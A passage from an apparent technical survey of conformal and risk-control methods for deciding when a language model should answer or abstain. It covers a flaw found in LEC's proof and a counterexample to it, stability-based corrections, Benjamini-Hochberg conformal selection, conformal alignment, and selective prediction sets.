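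Apart from the −1, LEC makes no allowance for sampling error. At a 5% limit with 400 accepted answers, it permits 19 errors, whereas the Clopper-Pearson test permits 12. With no errors, LEC needs 20 accepted answers to pass, compared with 59 for Clopper-Pearson. If the true error rate at t3 were 6%, a calibration set with 400 accepted answers would still pass LEC about 17% of the time. That alone does not violate a guarantee that holds on average, since other calibration sets may lead to thresholds with error rates well below the limit.

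In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues split each data set in half 500 times. With Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA and a 10% limit, the error rate among accepted test answers averaged 9.9% for LEC and 8.8% for a Clopper-Pearson baseline. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 5% limit, LEC accepted 72% of the right answers, while the baseline accepted 62%. The average error rates weight each split equally and count any split with no accepted answers as having an error rate of zero, so they are closer to a false discovery rate than to the ratio of expectations in the theorem.

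### The step that fails

Wang and colleagues claim that LEC keeps the calibration-averaged rate at or below alpha whenever the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. Their proof runs as follows:

1. At the chosen threshold, the linear losses of the n calibration questions add up to at most −1.
2. The new question's linear loss is less than 1, so the total over all n + 1 questions is below 0.
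3. By exchangeability, the new question's expected loss equals the expected total divided by n + 1, so it is at most 0.

Step 3 does not follow. The questions are interchangeable before the threshold is chosen, but the rule chooses a threshold because the calibration losses there are low, without using the new question. The new question's expected loss can therefore be higher than the average calibration loss. The step would be valid if the threshold were fixed in advance or depended on all n + 1 questions in the same way. The proof of conformal risk control avoids this problem only for losses that never rise as the threshold tightens, and the linear loss can rise.

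The earlier example of a system that is wrong 40% of the time, whatever its uncertainty score, shows this failure. With a 20% limit, LEC returns a threshold whenever the five most certain calibration answers are all correct, since 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. This happens in about 8% of calibration sets, and other patterns can pass too. Because answers that pass any threshold are still wrong 40% of the time, the calibration-averaged rate is 40% for any calibration set of five or more questions.

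No threshold is safe in that case, but LEC's guarantee can also fail when safe thresholds exist. The later stability paper by Wang and colleagues, which has the same first author as the LEC paper, gives an example.

### The exact counterexample

The uncertainty score in the counterexample is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error limit is 20%. Whether an answer is right depends only on which of four bands its score falls in.

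| Score band | Share of questions | Answers in the band | True accepted-error rate with the threshold at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 10% | All right | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 10% | All wrong | 50% |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 40% | All right | 16.7% |
| 0.60 to 1 | 40% | All wrong | 50% |

The true error rate meets the limit at thresholds up to 0.125, and again from 0.5 to 0.625. The operator has 25 calibration questions. To pass, a threshold must accept at least 5 answers if none are wrong, 10 if one is wrong, 15 if two are wrong, and so on.

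If the four bands contain 2, 3, 10 and 10 calibration questions, which is close to the expected split, a threshold at the top of the third band accepts 15 answers, 3 of them wrong, and the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. No threshold brings the sum down to −1, so the system declines every question.

Now suppose the bands contain 3, 1, 12 and 9 questions. The second band contributes only one wrong answer, so the sum at the top of the third band is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. The rule can accept one wrong answer from the fourth band, which brings the sum to −1.4. A second would bring it to −0.6, so the rule stops at the lowest calibration score in the fourth band. On average that score is 0.64, where the true error rate is 21.9%, but the observed rate is 2 errors in 17, or 12%.

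A shortage of errors in the second band allows the rule to accept answers at all, but it can also push the threshold too far into the fourth band. Calibration sets with more errors in the second band often lead the system to decline everything, so they contribute no accepted answers to offset the excess.

To get the exact rate, Wang and colleagues enumerated all 3,276 ways of dividing 25 questions among the four bands and weighted each by its probability. The rule returns a threshold for 46% of calibration sets. Averaged over all calibration sets, it accepts 25.97% of questions, and its expected linear loss is 0.00208. Dividing the loss by the acceptance rate shows that the calibration-averaged rate is 0.8 percentage points above 20%, or 20.80%. A separate simulation with 500,000 calibration sets gave a 99% confidence interval of 20.5% to 21.1%.

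This calculation uses the published algorithm, which considers only observed calibration scores as thresholds. The formula in the LEC paper also considers values between scores, and takes the upper end of all passing thresholds. Taken literally, the formula sets the threshold at the next calibration score after the last one that passes, which raises the rate to 25.0%.

The counterexample refutes the theorem, which claims to cover every exchangeable distribution, but it leaves the linear constraint intact. It also does not show that LEC fails on any real data set. The excess is small, the ranking is unusual, and Wang and colleagues found the case by searching 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. The theorem for LEC's two-model routing depends on the same faulty step.

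### LEC on real questions

Wang and colleagues also tested LEC on three benchmark data sets with four Qwen models and five error limits from 5% to 30%, using 100 random splits for each of the 60 settings. For each setting, they divided the total number of accepted errors by the total number of accepted answers, which matches the ratio in the guarantee.

| Data set | Settings | LEC over its limit | Whole interval above the limit |
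|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 20 | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 21 | 4 |

In 24 of the 60 settings, the model would have met the limit without abstaining. LEC exceeded the limit in 21 of the other 36, where abstention was necessary. In 18 of those 21, the excess was 0.31 percentage points or less. A rule designed to match the limit exactly will often exceed it slightly on a finite pool of questions, so the count of 21 is weak evidence by itself.

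The other three violations are larger, and all are on TriviaQA with a 5% limit, where LEC accepted few answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted answers to 2.6% of questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong. With Qwen3-8B, it accepted 4.9%, of which 6.5% were wrong, and with Qwen2.5-32B, it accepted 8.4%, of which 6.3% were wrong. The linear constraint makes this unsurprising, because dividing a given excess in expected loss by a small acceptance rate produces a larger excess in the error rate.

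The intervals in the last column reflect variation between splits of the same questions, not the uncertainty in applying the result to new questions. Each is calculated separately, so some of the 60 could lie above the limit by chance. The benchmarks suggest that LEC's error rate is usually close to its limit, and that LEC is least reliable when few answers qualify.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

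Angelopoulos gives a valid replacement for the faulty step. The loss on each of the n + 1 questions, including the new one, is computed at a threshold chosen using only the other n. By exchangeability, the average of these leave-one-out losses has the same expectation as the loss on a new question. LEC's proof fails because it uses a single threshold, fitted to n of the questions, to score all n + 1.

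The theorem then compares this average with the loss of a reference rule, which chooses one threshold from all n + 1 questions. The real rule is β-stable if its expected leave-one-out loss exceeds the reference rule's expected loss by at most β. If the reference rule has an expected loss of at most alpha − β, the real rule has an expected loss of at most alpha on a new question. The operator cannot run the reference rule, because doing so requires the new question's label, but can design it so that its expected loss is guaranteed to be at most alpha − β. For losses that never rise as the threshold tightens, β is zero, and the theorem reduces to ordinary conformal risk control.

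In the counterexample, the reference rule has an average linear loss of −0.0227 on 26 questions. Choosing each threshold without using the question being scored raises the average loss by 0.0248 to 0.0021, which is the amount by which LEC misses its target.

For selective classification, Angelopoulos adds alpha to every linear loss, which does not affect differences between thresholds. A change of threshold affects only the questions whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one question is removed. The rule is then β-stable with

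β = 2 × max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 1,000 calibration questions, a 5% limit and an average K of 10, β is 0.019. K depends on how long the running error rate stays close to the limit. Removing one question hardly moves the threshold if the error rate passes through the limit quickly, but can move it a long way if the rate stays just above the limit.

This bound applies to the expected loss over all questions. The error rate among accepted answers can therefore exceed alpha by up to β divided by the acceptance rate, according to the formula for the size of a violation. For a system that answers 40% of questions, a β of 0.019 would allow an excess of 4.7 percentage points. The corollary in the paper by Angelopoulos allows an excess of only β, but Wang and colleagues point out that this stronger claim does not follow from the bound on expected loss. They also tighten β by treating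 upward and downward moves separately, because a newly accepted answer can add up to 1 − alpha to the loss and a newly declined one at most alpha. This reduced the bound by 27% on one test distribution, which was still not enough to certify LEC.

### Estimating the correction

An operator doesn't know E[K] or β. Angelopoulos estimates β with the bootstrap, a method that treats the calibration set as if it were the whole population:

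1. Draw n + 1 questions at random from the calibration set, with replacement.
2. Choose the reference threshold from all of them, and a leave-one-out threshold for each question.
3. Calculate the average difference between the leave-one-out losses and the losses at the reference threshold.
4. Repeat many times, average the differences, and replace a negative result with zero.

The operator then lowers the target by the estimate. This correction has no finite-sample proof. The bootstrap is accurate under regular conditions with enough data, but Angelopoulos notes that its validity here is not trivial and leaves a guarantee to future work. The estimate may also be least reliable where it matters most, when the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds and small changes in the data move the chosen threshold a long way.

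The ImageNet test used 1,000 calibration images, a standard image classifier and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions. The estimated β was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with the corrected rule. Learn then Test, with a 10% failure probability, was more cautious than either rule, and its results varied more. Angelopoulos concludes that the uncorrected rule was essentially safe in this example, which covers only one accuracy target and one classifier, whose confidence ranked its predictions reasonably well.

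A correction of 0.006 would matter more in the running example. With 1,000 calibration questions, it lowers the largest allowed sum from 0 to −0.006 × 1,000 = −6. Only t2 meets this limit, so the system would accept 200 answers, as with fixed-sequence testing. The running example would have its own value of β, but its lowest sum is −6, so any correction above 0.006 would leave no usable threshold.

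### A safe anchor with a limited search

SC-LEC, the method in the stability paper by Wang and colleagues, avoids estimating β by restricting the search. It starts from an anchor, a threshold that has already passed a test, and searches only a short way beyond it. The labelled data for the final search must be separate from the data used to certify the anchor.

1. Use the scores in a selection set to fix 20 candidate anchors.
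2. On a certification set, calculate an upper bound on the expected linear loss at each candidate, with failure probability delta/20. A candidate qualifies if its bound is below zero. The distance below zero is its certified margin, η.
3. Take the qualifying candidate with the largest margin as the anchor, and calculate h, the number of calibration scores beyond the anchor that the search may examine.
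4. On the calibration set, test the anchor and the next h scores. Choose the loosest threshold at which errors − alpha × accepted answers is at most 0. If there is none, decline everything.

The paper gives two ways to calculate h. The direct version, SC-D, uses the largest whole number up to n that satisfies

(1 − alpha) × h ≤ (n + 1) × η × (1 − q)

Here q is an upper bound on the probability that the anchor fails the test in step 4. The right-hand side is the amount of expected loss the anchor can offset. With probability at least 1 − q, the rule accepts everything the anchor accepts, which contributes an expected loss of −η or lower. The left-hand side bounds the expected loss from the extra answers. A new question is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of falling among the h places beyond the anchor is at most h/(n + 1), and its loss there is at most 1 − alpha.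 The condition keeps the total expected loss at or below zero.

The other version, SC-S, derives h from the stability argument and requires a lower sum in step 4. When both versions use the same anchor and the limit is at most one third, SC-D always accepts at least as many answers as SC-S.

The margin is the acceptance rate multiplied by the gap between the limit and the accepted-error rate. An accurate anchor that accepts few answers therefore has a small margin. If the observed rates in the running example are the true rates, the margins are 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 at t1, 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 at t2 and 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 at t3. With 1,000 calibration questions, even an operator who knew the margin at t2 exactly could search only two scores beyond t2.

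In practice, the operator would have to certify the margin first, and the running example has too few labels for that, so SC-LEC accepts nothing. Even if the operator used all 1,000 questions to certify t2 alone, the upper bound on its linear loss would be about +0.012, and it must not exceed zero. Certification at these rates would take roughly 7,600 labels. The exact binomial test passes t2 with 1,000 labels because it uses only the accepted answers, while SC-LEC's bound averages over all questions and does not use the fact that every declined question has a loss of exactly zero.

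### What SC-LEC accepts in experiments

The benchmarks supplied far more labels. On CommonsenseQA, Wang and colleagues used 3,834 questions for certification and 2,738 for calibration. The table gives the acceptance rate, then the error rate among accepted answers, for a 20% limit. The results in the Learn then Test column come from applying Clopper-Pearson tests with a Bonferroni correction to 20 thresholds, using the certification and calibration labels together.

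| Data set and model | Error rate with no abstention | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-D | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 100.0% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% | 99.9% / 16.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 94.7% / 20.0% | 54.3% / 7.1% | 60.7% / 8.8% | 88.2% / 17.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 57.7% / 16.9% |
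| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 27.9% / 15.6% |

On CommonsenseQA, SC-D raised the anchor's acceptance rate by 6.4 to 10.3 percentage points across the four models. With Qwen2.5-32B, 23.4% of the added answers were wrong, above the 20% limit, but the low error rate below the anchor kept the overall error rate at 7.8%. This model could have answered every question and stayed within the limit, so SC-D declined more than a fifth of the questions unnecessarily.

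On TriviaQA, SC-D added at most 1.8 points, and SC-S could not accept any answers at this limit. The models made more errors on TriviaQA than on CommonsenseQA, which left smaller margins. For Qwen2.5-32B, the median certified margin was 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.082 on CommonsenseQA. The search could go 45 scores beyond the anchor on TriviaQA, compared with 279 on CommonsenseQA. Poor ranking does not explain the difference between the datasets, since the AUROCs were similar, at 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA.

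Learn then Test accepted more answers than SC-D in 51 of the 60 settings. They tied in three, where both declined every question. SC-D accepted more in the remaining six, all on ARC-Challenge, where both methods accepted over 99% of questions and differed by at most 0.25 percentage points. This is surprising because SC-LEC only has to control an average over final calibration sets, which should allow it to accept more. However, its proof relies on worst-case bounds that cancel that advantage.

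Much of the shortfall on CommonsenseQA comes from the choice of anchor. When Wang and colleagues used the loosest qualifying anchor instead of the one with the largest margin, SC-D's acceptance rate rose from 60.7% to 85.7% for Qwen3-8B and reached almost 100% for Qwen2.5-32B. The change helped less on TriviaQA, where the rate for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 39.0% to 53.2%, still below the 57.7% for Learn then Test, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.4%. On this evidence, an operator with one deployment has little reason to choose SC-LEC over Learn then Test. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish a practical advantage.

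### Large-sample and finite-grid results

Lin and Dong keep LEC's linear loss but claim control only in the limit of a large calibration set. When searching for a threshold, their method, A-CRC-QA, also requires that the largest average linear loss at that threshold or any stricter one, plus (1 − alpha)/(n + 1), be at most zero. This rules out a threshold that passes by luck after a stricter one has failed.

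In the running example, the average losses at t1, t2 and t3 are −0.004, −0.006 and −0.004, and the correction is just under 0.001. All three pass and t4 fails, so A-CRC-QA accepts 400 answers, the same number as LEC. As with fixed-sequence testing, the operator must choose a starting point. A threshold that accepts nothing has an average loss of zero, so if the list includes it, the worst loss is never below zero and no threshold can pass. With a 5% limit and 1,000 calibration questions, the strictest threshold on the list must accept at least 19 answers.

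The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a 15% limit on the error rate. On CoQA (conversational questions), A-CRC-QA accepted 46.2% of answers with an average error rate of 14.3%. On MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions), it accepted 58.7% with an average error rate of 13.8%. Lin and Dong report that these acceptance rates are 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than those of a method based on Hoeffding's bound. That method is a weak baseline because Hoeffding's bound is looser than Clopper-Pearson.

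Aldirawi, Li and Guo derive finite-sample bounds on the expected loss for thresholds on a grid in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. Angelopoulos also proves a grid bound, for losses between 0 and 1 that are zero at the safest setting. With 1,000 calibration examples and five thresholds, this bound allows the expected loss to exceed the limit by about 6.4 percentage points. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so it would still be more than half a percentage point with 100,000 examples. Bounds this general are too loose for a 5% limit unless the calibration set is very large.

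### Judging an averaged guarantee

Evaluations of these methods sometimes report a violation rate, the share of random splits in which the error rate among accepted test answers exceeds the limit. A low violation rate is reassuring for someone who will deploy only one threshold, but it is a standard for high-probability guarantees. A guarantee that holds on average can be met even when half the thresholds give error rates above the limit.

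Test-set noise adds to the number of splits that exceed the limit. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 15% meets a 15% limit under either guarantee, but its observed error rate will exceed 15% on about half of all large test sets. A-CRC-QA also checks the stricter thresholds, so we expect it to exceed the limit on fewer splits than LEC in most cases. That result would make A-CRC-QA the safer choice for a single deployment, but it would not show that LEC's average was above the limit. To test the averaged guarantee, an evaluator should divide the total number of accepted errors by the total number of accepted answers across all splits, including those in which the system declined everything.

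## Selecting answers from a batch with false discovery control

The methods so far fix a threshold before any new question arrives. An operator who answers questions in batches, such as a hospital that processes 500 records overnight, can look at the uncertainty scores of the new answers before choosing the threshold. Conformal selection (Jin and Candès) sets a threshold for each batch in this way and bounds the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong answers among those selected. In the running example, it accepts the same share of answers as LEC, and its guarantee has a valid proof.

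### A p-value for each answer

For each new answer, the method tests the hypothesis that the answer is wrong. Rejecting the hypothesis means accepting the answer. The evidence comes from the wrong calibration answers that look at least as certain. With n calibration questions, a new answer with uncertainty score u has the p-value

p(u) = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with U ≤ u) / (n + 1)

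In the running example, 16 wrong calibration answers pass t3, so a new answer that scores exactly t3 has a p-value of 17/1,001, or 1.7%.

An ordinary p-value would be the probability of such a low score given that the answer is wrong. It would compare the new answer with the 200 wrong calibration answers only, which gives 17/201, or 8.5%. The conformal p-value divides by all the questions, and has a different property:

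P(p ≤ s and the answer is wrong) ≤ s, for every s between 0 and 1

This limits a joint error rate, so accepting every answer with a p-value of at most 5% would reproduce conformal risk control and select t4.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg step

To control the share of errors among accepted answers, the p-value cut-off has to fall as the system accepts fewer answers. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, does this for a batch of m questions as follows:

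1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most alpha × k/m.
3. Accept the answers with the k smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, decline everything.

Because p-values rise with the uncertainty score, the result is a threshold. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, write the same rule as an estimate of the FDR at each threshold t:

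estimated FDR = m × (1 + wrong calibration answers accepted at t) / (n + 1) / (batch answers accepted at t)

The procedure picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate is at most alpha. Suppose 500 new questions arrive, with scores in the same proportions as in the calibration set.

| Threshold | Batch answers accepted | p-value at the threshold | Cut-off, 5% × k/500 | Estimated FDR | Passes? |
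|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 50 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | Yes |
| t2 | 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | Yes |
| t3 | 200 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.2% | Yes |
| t4 | 300 | 4.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | No |
| t5 | 500 | 20.1% | 5.0% | 20.1% | No |

At t3, the estimate is about 8.5 errors (500 × 17/1,001) divided by 200 accepted answers, or about 4.2%. The system accepts 40% of the batch, compared with 20% under fixed-sequence testing. The procedure can place the threshold at any score in the batch, and would accept about 220 answers if the errors between t3 and t4 were evenly spaced.

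*A constructive approach to selective risk control* (Gao, Hu and Zhao, 2024) shows that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is equivalent to correcting for selection repeatedly until nothing changes. With only the five thresholds available, the operator would start with a p-value cut-off of 5%, which accepts the 300 answers at t4. Since 300 of 500 answers remain, the cut-off falls to 5% × 300/500 = 3%, which leaves the 200 answers at t3. The cut-off then falls to 2%, but all 200 still pass, so the process stops.

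The rule is also close to LEC's, which requires the number of errors plus one to be at most 5% of the accepted calibration answers. Conformal selection takes the acceptance rate from the batch instead of the calibration set. When the two rates are equal, both methods allow the same number of errors. Conformal selection therefore accepts more answers than fixed-sequence testing because it gives up the high-probability guarantee, not because it uses the batch.

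With a small calibration set, the system cannot accept just a few answers. No p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so k, the number of accepted answers, must be at least m/(alpha × (n + 1)) if any are accepted. With 1,000 calibration questions, a batch of 500 and a 5% limit, the system accepts either at least ten answers or none.

### Why the false discovery rate stays below the limit

Jin and Candès prove the guarantee by considering one batch question at a time. If the procedure accepts k answers, each wrong one adds 1/k to the share of errors. It is enough to show that each of the m questions adds at most alpha/m on average. For right-or-wrong labels, the argument runs as follows:

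1. Pick a batch question and suppose that the procedure accepts its answer, which is wrong. The "1 +" in every other question's p-value stands for an unseen wrong answer with a low score. Replace it with the picked question's actual contribution, which is 1 if its score is no higher than the other question's and 0 otherwise.
2. The replacement lowers p-values only for answers that look more certain than the picked one. The procedure had already accepted those, so k does not change.
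3. Given that the procedure accepts the picked answer, k now depends on the picked question and the n calibration questions only as an unordered group.
4. By exchangeability, the picked question is equally likely to be any member of that group. The probability that its answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most alpha × k/m is therefore at most alpha × k/m. Multiplying by 1/k gives alpha/m.

The proof assumes exchangeability and no tied scores. Scores such as stated confidence often have ties, but an operator can break them by adding a little random noise.

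The guarantee holds even for the system that is wrong 40% of the time whatever its score, a case where LEC fails. With a 20% limit, conformal selection accepts any answers in at most half of all runs, but in those runs 40% of the accepted answers are wrong on average. Gui and colleagues note that Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the FDR to the ratio of expected errors to expected selections partly because no method can control that ratio when every hypothesis is true (in question answering, when every answer is wrong). A method can still meet an FDR limit in that case by rarely selecting any answers.

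### Conformal alignment

Conformal alignment applies conformal selection to the outputs of language models. An output is "aligned" if it meets a chosen criterion, such as agreement with a reference answer. Gui and colleagues train a small classifier to predict whether an output is aligned, and use its prediction as the confidence score instead of a single existing uncertainty score. The classifier must be trained on different labelled questions from those used to calibrate the p-values.

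Their question-answering experiments used TriviaQA and CoQA with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and measured how much these agreed in wording and meaning. They also prompted the model for the probability that its answer was true. Logistic regression combined these features into a prediction. An answer counted as right if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was at least 0.3, which is a loose criterion. Each batch had 500 questions, and they repeated each experiment 500 times.

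On TriviaQA, the average share of errors among selected answers stayed within every target from 5% to 95%. At a 5% target, the system selected about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. OPT was wrong about half the time overall, while LLaMA-2 was wrong less than a quarter of the time. For a 5% target, a simpler rule accepted an answer if the model gave it at least a 95% probability of being correct. This rule's error rate exceeded the target, and it selected fewer correct answers. For OPT, the model's own probability was one of the least useful features, and measures of word overlap between the sampled answers were the most useful.

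Whether a few hundred labelled examples are enough, as Gui and colleagues conclude, depends on the target false discovery rate. They used 70% of the labels to tune the features and train the classifier, so 500 labels left 150 for calibration. At a 5% target, the method must then select at least 67 answers from a batch of 500 if it selects any. With 100 labels, only 30 remain for calibration, and the minimum rises to 323.

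They also tested chest X-ray reports from a model they had fine-tuned. A report counted as aligned if an automatic labeller found the same result in it as in the radiologist's report for at least 12 of 14 findings. The FDR again stayed within the target, but the system selected a smaller share of the aligned reports. They acknowledge that the labeller can disagree with human judgement, so the guarantee covers alignment as measured by the labeller, not clinical accuracy.

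Later work extends the selection step. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts it to questions that arrive in a stream, and reports that the adapted method selected most of the good answers in a repeat of the LLaMA-2 set-up. *ACS* (2025) proposes an interactive version. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the procedure is too cautious because conformal p-values are larger than the "oracle" p-values an operator could compute if the new labels were known. It proposes a likelihood-ratio method instead. This objection is weaker for right-or-wrong labels. If only wrong calibration answers count in the numerator, as in the formula above, the two p-values are identical for every wrong answer. Jin and Candès recommend this kind of score because it can bring the FDR close to its limit.

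### COIN's comparison with conformal alignment

In the COIN paper, Wang and colleagues object that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure causes "unnecessary rejection of many correct answers". In two settings, COIN reached a power (the share of correct answers accepted) of 0.85 and 0.92, while conformal alignment reached only 0.49 and 0.48.

These figures compare COIN, which is designed for a high-probability guarantee, with conformal alignment, which controls an average over batches. The scoring favours COIN's type of guarantee because it counts any trial over the limit as zero. A method whose error rate averages exactly the limit will exceed it in roughly half of its trials, so it would score about 0.5 even if it accepted nearly every right answer. Both of conformal alignment's results are close to 0.5. The published averages are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from these zeros.

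With the same score and calibration data, conformal selection should usually accept more answers than COIN, as it does in the running example, because it makes a smaller allowance for sampling error. Conformal alignment could still accept fewer if its classifier ranks answers poorly or uses too many labels. A fair comparison would give both methods the same score and labels.

Wang and colleagues also object that conformal alignment is slow because it compares every new answer with the whole calibration set. But an operator can sort the scores of the wrong calibration answers once and look up each new score in the sorted list, which takes far less time than generating the answers. Waiting for the batch to fill is a more serious delay for users.

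### Prediction sets for selected questions

Some systems return several candidate answers to each accepted question, such as a shortlist of diagnoses. The operator may want the right answer to be among the candidates for 95% of the accepted questions. An ordinary conformal set does not guarantee this, because its 95% coverage is an average over all questions, accepted or not.

Selection breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. Before selection, a new question is as likely as any calibration question to hold any given rank by certainty. A question selected for being among the 200 most certain in a batch of 500 is no longer comparable with the full calibration set, which includes many questions that the same rule would exclude.

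Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, solve this by finding the calibration questions that remain comparable to each accepted question. They swap the accepted question with each calibration question in turn and rerun the selection. If the procedure accepts the calibration question in its new position, they add it to a reference set. They then build the accepted question's prediction set from that reference set alone.

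Selecting the 200 most certain answers in a batch doesn't require repeating the selection. The reference set is every calibration question with a lower uncertainty score than the most certain declined question in the batch, which is about 400 questions in the running example. A 95% set contains every candidate that scores no higher than the 381st smallest of the right answers' scores on those questions. If there are no ties, coverage among accepted questions is between 95% and about 95.2%, averaged over calibration sets and batches.

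The selection rule must be symmetric: reordering the calibration questions must not change which new questions it accepts. Accepting the 200 most certain answers, applying a fixed threshold and using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are all symmetric rules, but giving extra weight to the latest calibration questions breaks the symmetry. Under a symmetric rule, swapping an accepted question with any question in its reference set would not affect the selection, so they are still exchangeable.

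If the rule uses calibration labels, as conformal selection does, the reference set can change with the label that the swap assigns to the new question. The operator must then check each possible answer separately, which is practical for a five-option question. Jin and Ren obtain exact coverage this way for questions chosen by conformal selection. For the same case, *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) gives a guarantee that they describe as approximate. Its method controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected questions whose sets miss the right answer. For a batch of one, this rate is a joint error rate, like the FDR, so an ordinary 95% set already satisfies a 5% limit on it.

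Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, let the operator fix both the acceptance rate and the error limit, at the cost of larger sets. Their exact version, SCRC-T, works in two stages:

1. Choose the strictest threshold that accepts the required share of the n calibration questions and the new question together, using only their confidence scores.
2. Apply conformal risk control to the accepted calibration questions, enlarging the prediction sets until the error rate is low enough.

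The threshold treats all n + 1 questions alike, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable, but the system must recalculate it for every new question. Jin and Ren's results show that ordinary coverage doesn't require this recalculation. A threshold calculated once, at a fixed quantile of the calibration scores, also gives exact coverage when the accepted calibration questions are the reference set.

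The published formula for the second stage mistakenly rounds the permitted number of misses up, while conformal risk control requires rounding down. With 400 accepted calibration questions and a 5% limit, the formula allows 20 misses instead of 19, and the error rate for a new accepted question can reach 21/401, or 5.2%. Xu and colleagues also describe a search for first-stage thresholds that give smaller sets, but they state that their validity theorem does not cover the search's output.

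The other version, SCRC-I, calculates both thresholds once and has a high-probability guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with a 70% acceptance rate and a 10% error limit, it had an error rate of 9.6% and returned sets of about 2.5 of the ten classes. That error rate is surprisingly close to the limit, because with 10,000 calibration images and a 5% failure probability, the published rule would allow an error rate of at most about 7.7% among accepted calibration images. The experiments probably used a smaller correction, so they are weak evidence about how large the sets would be under the proven rule.

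### When to use a batch method

Conformal selection suits work that can wait and where the harm depends on the overall share of errors. An archive might label 50,000 documents and send the declined ones to staff, or a laboratory might choose which machine-written summaries to use without review. Large batches work better because in small ones the FDR moves towards the joint error rate and the threshold varies more. In the running example, t3 passes in a batch of 20 only if at least seven answers fall at or below it, which happens in about 75% of batches. The same answer can therefore pass in one batch and fail in another.

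A fixed threshold is better for live questions because the system can accept or decline each answer immediately and consistently. With a high-probability guarantee, it also suits an operator who will calibrate once and use the result for months. If the operator instead runs conformal selection every night with the same calibration set, and that set happens to let an unsafe threshold pass, the error rate would exceed the limit night after night. Fresh calibration labels for each batch would avoid this but require much more labeling.

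Using the batch's own scores only partly protects against a change in the questions. Suppose half the answers in a new batch of 500 are wrong, but right and wrong answers each have the same score distributions as before. Only about 140 answers now pass t3, which raises the estimated FDR to 6.1%, so the procedure tightens the threshold to t2. It then accepts about 66 answers with an estimated FDR of 3.8%, but about five of them, or 7.5%, are wrong. The procedure adjusts for the smaller number of answers that pass, but it still uses the old calibration set to estimate how many of them are wrong.

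## Getting more answers accepted at the same error limit

In the running example, the valid high-probability searches accept at most 200 of the 1,000 answers. An operator who wants to accept more without raising the 5% error limit can improve the model or the uncertainty score, enlarge the calibration set, or pass the declined questions to a second system.

### What decides the acceptance rate

Let a be the model's accuracy over all questions. Let F_right(t) and F_wrong(t) be the shares of right and wrong answers that pass threshold t. The accepted-error rate is then

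R(t) = (1 − a) F_wrong(t) / [ a F_right(t) + (1 − a) F_wrong(t) ]

Rearranging, R(t) is at most alpha exactly when

F_right(t) / F_wrong(t) ≥ (1 − alpha)/alpha × (1 − a)/a

How much more likely right answers must be to pass the threshold than wrong ones depends only on the error limit and the model's accuracy. The ratio the system achieves depends only on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. With a 5% limit, right answers must be at least 19 times as likely to pass as wrong ones if the model is right half the time, 4.75 times as likely at 80% accuracy, and about 2.1 times as likely at 90%. At 95% accuracy, the system can answer everything and stay within the limit.

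In the running example, the ratio is 6.0 at t3 and 3.3 at t4, so on the observed rates only t3 and the stricter thresholds meet the limit. If the model's accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and the score separated correct from wrong answers as well as before, t4 would meet the limit too. The system could then answer 65% of questions, with 3.2% of those answers wrong.

More labels let the operator get closer to the loosest safe threshold. Badshah and colleagues varied the number of labels with Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents. With a 15% error limit, the judge's acceptance rate was 25% with 200 labels, 41% with 500, 49% with 1,000 and 53% with 1,500. Each extra label helps less because labels cannot change the loosest safe threshold itself. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% with 1,000 labels lowered the acceptance rate from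 49% to 37%. These figures come from a search without a correction, so a fully valid procedure would accept fewer answers.

The labelling rule also affects how many verdicts the system accepts. On Natural Questions, with a different judge and the same 5% limit, the system accepted 56% of verdicts when a language model compared the candidate answers with the references, and none when the comparison required an exact match. Exact matching marks correct paraphrases as wrong, so it can count sound verdicts as errors. A more lenient rule isn't purely an improvement, though, because it changes what counts as an error under the limit.

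### Two scores that rank the same answers

Suppose the operator computes two more scores, B and C, for the same 1,000 answers and sets five thresholds for each, which accept the same numbers of answers as before.

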